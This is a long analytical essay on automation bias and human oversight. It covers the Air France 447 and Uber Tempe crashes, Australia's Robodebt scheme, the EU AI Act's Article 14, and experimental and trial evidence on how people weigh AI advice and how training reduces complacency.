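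In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

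US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. According to Elish, an autopilot's certification counts it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's alone.

Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer's responsibility rather than the technicians'. Elish suggests this was because investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known, and because the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong.

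Elish studies how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Her concept also needs a standard for judging how much control a person had. Without one, any criticism of an operator could count as misplaced, just as any missed warning could count as complacency. Elish acknowledges that the Air France pilots had enough altitude and information to recover, so the headlines can be faulted for leaving out other causes but not for blaming innocent people.

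### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Elish discussed the case when only preliminary findings were available, and predicted that self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones. The later findings allow a better test of that prediction.

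The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Vasquez had to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. The last few seconds went like this:

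| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
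| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to act in the meantime. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

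Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

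Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, they found that 18 operators had broken the phone ban in about ten months. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, though she had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

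### Testing the concept on Tempe

Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The brakes worked and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez needed to respond instantly only because she had been looking down, though *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect that of anyone in such a situation. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

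The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. They called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency may explain why she felt safe looking away, but she also chose to start a show shortly before the car went onto public roads.

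Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone. She had told investigators that she was using the tablet, but its records did not support this. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial settled what she had been looking at.

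The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That was her most important job, but Uber had also removed the second operator and given her that person's work. Her lawyer argued that with nobody else in the car, a crash would happen eventually.

The outcome partly fits Elish's concept, because the only person convicted of a crime was the one sitting nearest to the machine. It fits less well in that Vasquez deserved some of the blame and the technology did not end up looking faultless. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, Arizona suspended the company's testing, and federal investigators published its failures in detail.

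A person can deserve blame and still be given too much of it. One way to divide the blame is to ask who could have prevented the death. Vasquez could have done so by watching the road. Uber could have left the Volvo's automatic braking on, warned the operator earlier, kept two people in the car or reviewed its own recordings. After the crash, it fixed the radar problem, removed the one-second delay, brought back the second operator and installed a camera that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. Uber had evidently been able, before the crash, to change the conditions in which a single glance at a phone could be fatal.

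### Robodebt

The operator in Tempe failed at a task that was still hers, whereas the Australian government removed most of the human checking under its Robodebt scheme. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual totals, so Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

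Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She correctly reports no income and receives the full amount for 13 fortnights. The system averages her earnings over the whole year and gets A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$50. It therefore calculates that she owes A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, when she owes nothing. The average would have been right for someone with the same pay all year.

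A mismatch like this is a good reason to investigate, and officials had long responded by asking employers for payroll records, though they sometimes used averages too. Under Robodebt, the average became enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it, often with payslips from jobs they had left years before. The department went from making about 20,000 such checks a year to starting about that many a week at the scheme's peak.

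The government had redefined the task. It originally had to find out whether someone had been overpaid in particular fortnights, which requires evidence about those fortnights. Instead, it looked for people whose reports differed from an average and collected the money if they could not explain the difference. This left the checking to recipients, and those with few records or little confidence in dealing with officials were the least able to do it.

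In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it stopped relying on averages alone. In 2021, the court approved a class action settlement and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid about A$751 million. The government agreed to refund what people had paid, cancel the rest and add A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

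The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal sent to cabinet did not mention any need to change the law. The commission heard from the families of people who took their own lives after receiving debt notices. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

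In many Robodebt cases, no officer gathered payslips, and some of those who saw the results did not trust them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned her superiors that the scheme was producing false debts. Calling this automation bias would be a mistake, because an officer shows that bias when she has the payslips in front of her and still trusts the calculated debt. Training staff to be more sceptical would not have helped Taylor, who was already sceptical but lacked the authority to stop the scheme.

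The software behind "Robodebt" did what officials had decided it should do, although the name suggests that a robot was to blame. At first, recipients took the blame rather than operators or designers, in letters that treated them as having misreported their income. Elish describes a similar pattern in early reports on Google's self-driving cars, which attributed nearly every collision to the human drivers around them.

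### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law tries to prevent both kinds of failure by regulating human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. These include systems that employers use to select job applicants and that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits.

Most of the article concerns the *provider*, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

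- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

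These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

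The requirement on automation bias is modest. Being aware of a bias does not necessarily protect people from it, as the trained doctors' results in the Pakistani trial suggest. Article 14 also might not have stopped Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and questions the whole approach. Some of the policies restrict decisions made without human involvement, while others require that officials be able to override the algorithm or that their involvement be "meaningful".

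Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and seldom improve the result. Green concludes that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer a complaint about its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built the system.

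Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 1,000 wrong. Officials review every decision. They correct 20% of the errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,000 correct decisions. That removes 200 errors and adds 180, leaving 980 wrong decisions. The agency can truthfully say that a person reviewed every case, and that may win approval for a system the public would otherwise have rejected.

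Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. He calls this *institutional oversight* because it no longer relies on one official to catch errors in individual cases.

### When oversight can work

One reply to Green is that he has shown oversight often fails, but not that it must. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary and sufficient for an effective overseer. She must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and be motivated to do the job.

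These conditions distinguish cases that are all called "human error". Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could brake, but she did not keep watching. Taylor knew that the debts were wrong and cared, but had no power to stop them. The clerk with 20 minutes can correct any record and wants to, but has too little time to find the wrong ones. A warning about automation bias would not have solved Vasquez's or Taylor's problem, and prosecuting an inattentive driver does not give the next driver a second person in the car.

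Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They propose dividing the work among people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned, and people who enforce the rules. At Uber, a supervisor who watched the recordings could have found distracted operators before a crash. An official with authority over the Robodebt scheme could have compared a sample of the debts with payslips and stopped the scheme. Their proposal is close to Green's institutional oversight. The two sides differ mainly on whether a government should be allowed to use a system before anyone has shown that its overseers can do their job.

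The time that oversight requires is easy to overlook. Faas and colleagues told groups of psychologists and computer scientists that university rules required a person to check an AI's marking, then gave them 20 minutes to oversee its marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to get wrong. The workshops were small, so they show how such a task can feel rather than how many errors people catch.

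Article 26 does not mention time, though the "necessary support" it requires might include it. Suppose an employer gives an experienced, trained recruiter full authority to overrule an AI system, but only 20 minutes to approve its decisions on 200 applicants. She has the competence, training and authority that the law requires, but only six seconds for each applicant. If she approves an unfair rejection, an investigator should ask who set the time limit before asking why she missed the error.

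## How common the errors are and whether they outweigh the gains

An investigator who looks into one unfair rejection sees the system's mistake but not the applicants it judged fairly. Most experiments on automation bias also overrepresent errors, because researchers need many examples of wrong advice to study its effects.

People who think the problem is exaggerated may mean that the errors are rare, that the people who made them had good reason to rely on the machine, or that the machine prevents more errors than it causes. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. For example, a nearly perfect machine could cause very few errors even among people who never check it and have no good reason to trust it.

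### A thousand X-rays

Suppose doctors have to decide whether each of 1,000 X-rays shows a fracture, with advice from software that gets 900 of them right. Without advice, the doctors are right 80% of the time, both on the X-rays the software gets right and on those it gets wrong. With advice, they are right 95% of the time when the software is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong.

| Correct decisions | Software right (900) | Software wrong (100) | All 1,000 |
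|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Doctors with advice | 855 | 50 | 905 |

The advice prevents 135 errors and adds 30. The added errors affect only 3% of the X-rays, so a hospital could fairly call them rare. But on the 100 X-rays the software gets wrong, the doctors' errors rise from 20 to 50, so a critic could just as fairly say that wrong advice makes doctors two and a half times as likely to err.

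Advice raises accuracy by 15 points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong, so the gain would disappear if the software were wrong about a third of the X-rays. It would also disappear if each added error did 4.5 times as much harm as each prevented error would have done (135 prevented / 30 added).

Both break-even points depend on the assumption that the doctors find the X-rays the software gets wrong as easy as the rest. In practice, both the doctors and the software may well miss a faint fracture. Suppose that on their own the doctors would be right about only 60 of the 100 X-rays that the software gets wrong, and 740 of the rest. Their average would still be 80%, and if their results after advice were unchanged, they would still gain 105 correct decisions. But the advice would now prevent 115 errors and add only 10. The gain would then disappear only if the software were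 wrong on 56% of the X-rays, or if an added error did 11.5 times as much harm as a prevented one would have done.

### How often people give up a correct answer

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on how often people rely too much on decision aids, with a focus on healthcare. They found 13,821 papers and kept 74. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), gives the results in more detail. By the rows of her table, 31 of the studies were in healthcare, 27 in aviation and 16 in other fields, although two of the printed totals are one lower. In most of the studies, people performed better overall with the aid.

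Four of the healthcare studies counted negative consultations and found them in 6% to 11% of cases. In Friedman's study, doctors lost the correct diagnosis in 6% of cases and gained it in 12%. Berner found 21 reversals from right to wrong in 272 cases, or 8%. In Westbrook's study, 7% of answers went from right to wrong, but the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. McKibbon reported a rate of 11%.

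These rates are too high to call the errors rare, but they need context. If Westbrook's 7% is a share of all answers, clinicians gave up about a quarter of their correct answers and corrected about 39% of their wrong ones. Since most of their first answers were wrong, they gained far more than they lost. McKibbon's clinicians searched electronic sources they had chosen themselves, so their reversals may be weak evidence of deference to a machine's recommendation. Goddard notes that researchers usually reported these reversals incidentally and had no control group.

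Goddard combined four other studies that did have a control group. Three tested whether doctors repeated a computer's misreading of an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and the fourth compared how well nurses found errors in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders. Wrong decisions were 26% more likely with the computer's output (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the raw counts, people were wrong in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the computer's output and 172 of 407 (42%) without it.

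So most of the people who gave the computer's wrong answer would probably have been wrong without it too, because these were hard cases. The computer accounted for only about 12 of the 54 percentage points. If wrong advice also raised the error rate by 12 points in the fracture example, it would add 12 errors instead of 30.

Error rates varied across the other studies in the review. In a 1997 aviation study, Mosier and colleagues found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors, whereas Skitka's students made more commission errors than omission errors. Results also varied for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. In four studies, inaccurate software made people worse at both finding disease and recognising healthy images. In another four, people found more disease but also raised more false alarms. A few studies that could have detected automation bias found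 none. Moberg attributed one such result to the software's false marks being generally unlike the mistakes people made, which made them easy for readers to dismiss.

Goddard adds that studies rarely stated how accurate the system was, so a hospital cannot work out how many errors to expect, even with a precise estimate of how often people follow wrong advice.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

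A doctor who follows wrong advice may still have been reasonable to rely on the software. In the fracture example, a doctor who always accepted the software's answer would make 100 errors, including 80 on X-rays she would have read correctly alone. But she would make 900 correct decisions, compared with 800 for her unaided colleagues. If she could not tell good advice from bad, she could not do better than this.

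The doctors in the example can tell the difference to some extent. Without advice they would misread 180 of the X-rays that the software reads correctly, and the advice fixes 135 of these, or 75%. They would correctly read 80 of the X-rays that the software gets wrong, and the advice spoils 30 of these, or 37.5%. They therefore accept good corrections twice as readily as bad ones, which is how they reach 905, five more than the software alone. (This assumes that seeing the software's answer never makes anyone less likely to give it.)

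Showing that any of the 30 spoiled readings were unreasonable would require evidence that the doctors knew, or could easily have found out, something that should have made them reject the advice. Some experiments provide such evidence more clearly than others. Skitka's students knew the gauges were always right, and the pilots who shut down an engine acted against their own view of what a fire warning proves. The pathologists who moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates are harder to fault.

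Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in the kind of decision that public officials make. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this experiment or in a second one.

In these experiments, automation bias meant only deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. If participants trusted both too much, but equally, the comparison would not show it. The result is still evidence against the idea that people are especially inclined to defer to computers.

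The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern is harder to defend as reasonable reliance, since a stereotype is not a good reason to trust a prediction about a particular teacher.

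Average error rates can hide this kind of selective use. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts low performance for 100 teachers, 50 from the majority and 50 from a minority, and officials act on 20 of those predictions. They have acted on 20% of the wrong predictions whether the teachers affected are ten from each group or five from the majority and 15 from the minority.

### Advice that people use too little

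Some researchers think the larger problem is that people ignore good advice. The luggage screeners and recruiters lost accuracy this way, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, estimate how far people fall short of ideal use. In their model, a person combines her own evidence with an AI's by adding them:

combined evidence = h + w × a

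Here h is the person's evidence, a is the AI's, and w is the weight she gives the AI. Both h and a are in log-odds, so adding them is the same as multiplying odds. If the two sources share no evidence, the ideal weight is 1.

Suppose the invoice clerk first thinks a bill is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent. Her own evidence favors genuine by 3 to 1, and the software's separate evidence favors fraudulent by 9 to 1. She should conclude that the odds are 9 / 3, or 3 to 1, that the bill is fraudulent. But if she gives the software's evidence a weight of only 0.285, its 9 to 1 shrinks to about 1.9 to 1. She then concludes that the bill is more likely to be genuine, by about 1.6 to 1, and pays it.

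Kong and colleagues estimate the weight people give AI, relative to the ideal, at 0.285. The estimate comes from ChatBench, an experiment in which workers recruited online answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model from Meta. The researchers analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

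| Percentage correct | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4 | 78.7 |
| Workers with AI | 85.1 | 79.5 |

Across both groups, workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% of the time with AI. Those with GPT-4o would have been right even more often if they had always accepted its answer. For workers with Llama, accuracy did not clearly differ from the AI's.

The workers gave AI about a quarter of the ideal weight, but this reduced their accuracy less than one might expect. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o on about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by only 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Unlike the rule, the workers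 had read the AI's answer and could judge its reasoning.

The ideal weight may also be too strict a standard for the workers. The researchers estimated the strength of the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. The workers saw only one answer, so they could not know that GPT-4o was nearly always right about one question and usually wrong about another. Some of their apparent undertrust may come from this lack of information, or from having written down an answer first. Kong and colleagues also warn that results from online workers answering multiple-choice questions may not apply to medicine or hiring.

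The model also describes *correlation neglect*, in which people treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Suppose the software flags a bill as possible fraud because it is unusually large, which the clerk has also noticed. The bill's size favors fraud by 3 to 1. But the clerk also knows that the supplier has just delivered an unusually large order, which favors a genuine bill by 5 to 1. Together, these put the odds at 5 to 3 that the bill is genuine. If she treats the software's warning as new evidence, she counts the bill's size twice and gets odds of 9 to 5 for fraud, a mistake she would have avoided without the software.

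In the model, if people ignore the overlap completely, a weak enough AI makes them less accurate whenever

share of the AI's evidence that the person already has > 1 − w / 2

At full weight, this can happen if more than half of the AI's evidence is already familiar. At a weight of 0.285, more than about 86% must be familiar. Trusting the AI less therefore gives some protection against counting the same evidence twice, but it also wastes good advice. In the experiment, the estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data did not support the idea that workers ignored the overlap completely, so correlation neglect probably did little harm. It could matter more for two radiology aids trained on the same textbook signs that every radiologist already looks for.

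Professionals may also fail to benefit from AI advice. Kong and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), which found that AI predictions may not make expert radiologists more accurate.

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but matching the better of the two is a demanding standard. In the fracture example, doctors with advice only just meet it, with 905 correct decisions to the software's 900. With 880, they would have failed it despite being right about 80 more X-rays than without the software. The ChatBench workers with GPT-4o likewise did better than people alone but worse than the model alone. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that people waste some of what a machine can offer, but it does not show that advice makes them worse at their work. A hospital needs to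 compare aided doctors with unaided ones, and it also needs to consider the software's own accuracy if it might let the software diagnose patients by itself.

### The MASAI mammography trial

The strongest evidence that a machine's benefits can outweigh its errors in real work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The researchers then followed the women for two years to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For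 Breast Cancer* gives the counts:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI. NDTV describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), AI-supported screening was *non-inferior*, which means that the trial ruled out an increase in interval cancers larger than a preset limit. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which would be about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened.

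Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all the cancers in its group, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If all the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, so most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later or never. Finding one early could save a woman's life or lead to treatment she did not need, and a two-year follow-up cannot show which.

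Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that radiologists stop looking when they have AI. If they had, interval cancers or false alarms would probably have increased, unless the AI was good enough to compensate. The trial does not show how often radiologists set aside a correct suspicion because the AI flagged nothing, and some of the 82 interval cancers could have been missed that way. The trial supports the claim that the benefits outweigh the errors in this programme, but it does not establish how common the errors are or whether they were reasonable.

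A larger trial may settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports on a £10 million programme that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If the programme divides the women evenly, follows them as the Swedish trial did and finds interval cancers at the same rate, its standard group would have about 600, compared with 93 in the Swedish standard group. A 12% reduction would then be just large enough to distinguish from no change.

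### Whether experiments exaggerate

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment with planted errors did much worse than the Swedish trial would suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains why the experiment's figures do not carry over directly to practice. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to make the supposed AI seem credible, so the 12 wrong ones were among the other 40, an error rate of 30%. A screening programme would be unlikely to keep using software that was wrong that often.

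Frequent errors exaggerate the total harm. If the software in the fracture example were wrong about 30% of the X-rays, the advice would prevent 105 errors and add 90, a net gain of only 15. If it were wrong about 5%, the advice would prevent about 143 and add 15, a net gain of about 128. Human oversight would look like a failure in the first case and a success in the second, even though the doctors' response to right advice, and their response to wrong advice, would be the same in both.

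However, doctors may not respond in the same way. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people are more likely to follow wrong advice from a highly accurate system. Planted errors could therefore exaggerate both the total number of errors and people's ability to catch each one. Suppose the software is wrong about only 5% of X-rays, but doctors correctly read just 20% of those instead of 50%. The advice would add 30 errors per thousand X-rays instead of 15. The net gain would still be about 113 because the software fails so seldom, but a patient whose X-ray it misread would be much worse off.

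Participants in experiments also have less at stake, since a wrong answer harms nobody. The experts in more realistic studies showed weaker bias or none, though they knew more than the online workers. According to Goddard, inexperienced people were often more likely to follow wrong advice but also tended to gain the most from decision aids. An experiment with novices may therefore exaggerate both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of right advice.

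Other features of experiments make people more careful than usual. Someone who knows that a researcher is recording her answers may suspect a trick and check advice she would accept at work. Most experiments also last an hour or less, without phone calls or a backlog, whereas an employee may have used the same reliable software for years. It is hard to say how much this matters, because researchers would have to plant errors in people's ordinary work without telling them to find out, which would be unethical in a hospital.

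Errors that real systems make can provide some of the missing evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. These figures don't show how many of the clinicians would have made the same mistake alone. But the unnecessary treatment suggests that people follow wrong advice outside the laboratory too, even if the rate is lower than the 54% in Goddard's combined experiments.

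### Severe errors and shared errors

Counting errors can mislead if a few of them are disastrous. In the fracture example, suppose that 29 of the 30 added errors each do as much harm as a typical prevented error. The remaining error would cancel the whole gain if it did more harm than 106 typical ones. A study of 300 X-rays would have about a one in four chance of including an error that happens once in a thousand X-rays. A hospital could therefore see a large benefit in its own test and still be wrong to buy the software.

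This objection applies to people too. Unaided doctors make disastrous mistakes, and software that prevents 135 errors may prevent some of those. Judging the risk requires counting severe errors both with and without the machine. The Swedish researchers made a similar comparison. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* quotes their conclusion, which reports fewer interval cancers "with unfavourable characteristics" in the AI group. For screening, then, the available evidence does not suggest that AI has replaced many small errors with a few severe ones. The risk may be different on a flight deck, where a false warning can lead a crew to shut down a healthy engine.

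Machines can also cause many people to make the same mistake. Suppose a patient sees two doctors who work independently, each of whom is wrong 20% of the time. Both will be wrong in 4% of cases. If both doctors use the software from the fracture example, they are both wrong in about 2.7% of all cases, which is an improvement. But the average hides two very different groups of patients:

| Chance that both doctors are wrong | Without software | With the same software |
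|---|---|---|
| X-rays the software reads correctly | 4% | 0.25% |
| X-rays the software gets wrong | 4% | 25% |

A second opinion is usually a good safeguard, but it helps much less when hospitals share software that regularly misses a certain kind of fracture. Patients with that fracture, who most need a second opinion, could visit one hospital after another and keep getting the same wrong answer. Similarly, a job applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same unfair hiring system, she may be rejected each time.

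One advantage of shared errors over scattered ones is that people can fix them all at once. When a hospital discovers that its software misses a certain fracture, the manufacturer can correct the software everywhere, whereas doctors with different bad habits have to be corrected one by one. But the hospital has to discover the fault first. If its doctors have come to read X-rays as the software does, comparing their opinions may not reveal the fault, and the hospital may learn of it only when patients return in pain.

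## Which measures reduce the errors

To catch errors before patients return in pain, a hospital could change how its doctors train, when they see the software's answer, how easily they can check it, what they are held accountable for, or how the hospital measures results. All of these measures take time or money, and several reduce one kind of error but not another.

### Practising with a machine that fails

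People usually learn to use a machine while it is working properly. They may hear that it sometimes fails, but they don't see it fail during training. Researchers in Berlin tested whether people check a machine more if it does fail during training.

Participants in their experiments looked after a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers compared these clicks with the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. This let them measure complacency directly, as Moray and Inagaki had wanted, instead of inferring it from missed failures.

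In an experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave some participants false diagnoses during training and only warned the others that the diagnostic aid could fail. The first group later checked diagnoses more thoroughly. People who followed a false diagnosis tended to check less, so the training should prevent some commission errors, although the experiment showed a clear effect only on checking. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that the training did not make people look at the system more often while the aid indicated no fault.

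Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse with 23 engineering students. In one group's training, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults, while the other group received only a warning. Afterwards, the students who had seen missed alarms requested information about 19 times a minute while all seemed well, compared with 14 times for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the other group. But about three quarters of each group followed a false diagnosis at the end.

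Training on one kind of failure therefore seems to protect people only against that kind. An invoice clerk who practises on misread totals may learn to compare totals with the paper, but not to look for duplicate bills that the software fails to flag. The advantage can also be short-lived. At the second missed alarm, the students who had received only a warning did almost as well as the others (22% overlooked it), presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first one. Learning from a failure on the job may be acceptable in an accounts department but too dangerous in an aircraft.

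Seeing an aid fail once can make people less likely to follow a false diagnosis some time later. In *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 88 engineering students worked with a similar aid that gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of them had already seen one at the start. Two of these 44 students followed the final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 11 people made the error. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others, and took no measurably longer.

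Complete checking did not always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed hardly aware of what they had seen. A firm can require its clerk to open every scan and record that she did, but that record doesn't show whether she took in the contents.

The missed-alarm training took an hour, so a firm that already has a simulator could add it with little effort. But participants had first spent about four hours on an introduction that included finding faults without the aid. People who cannot do that will struggle to check the aid's diagnoses, even if they are suspicious of them.

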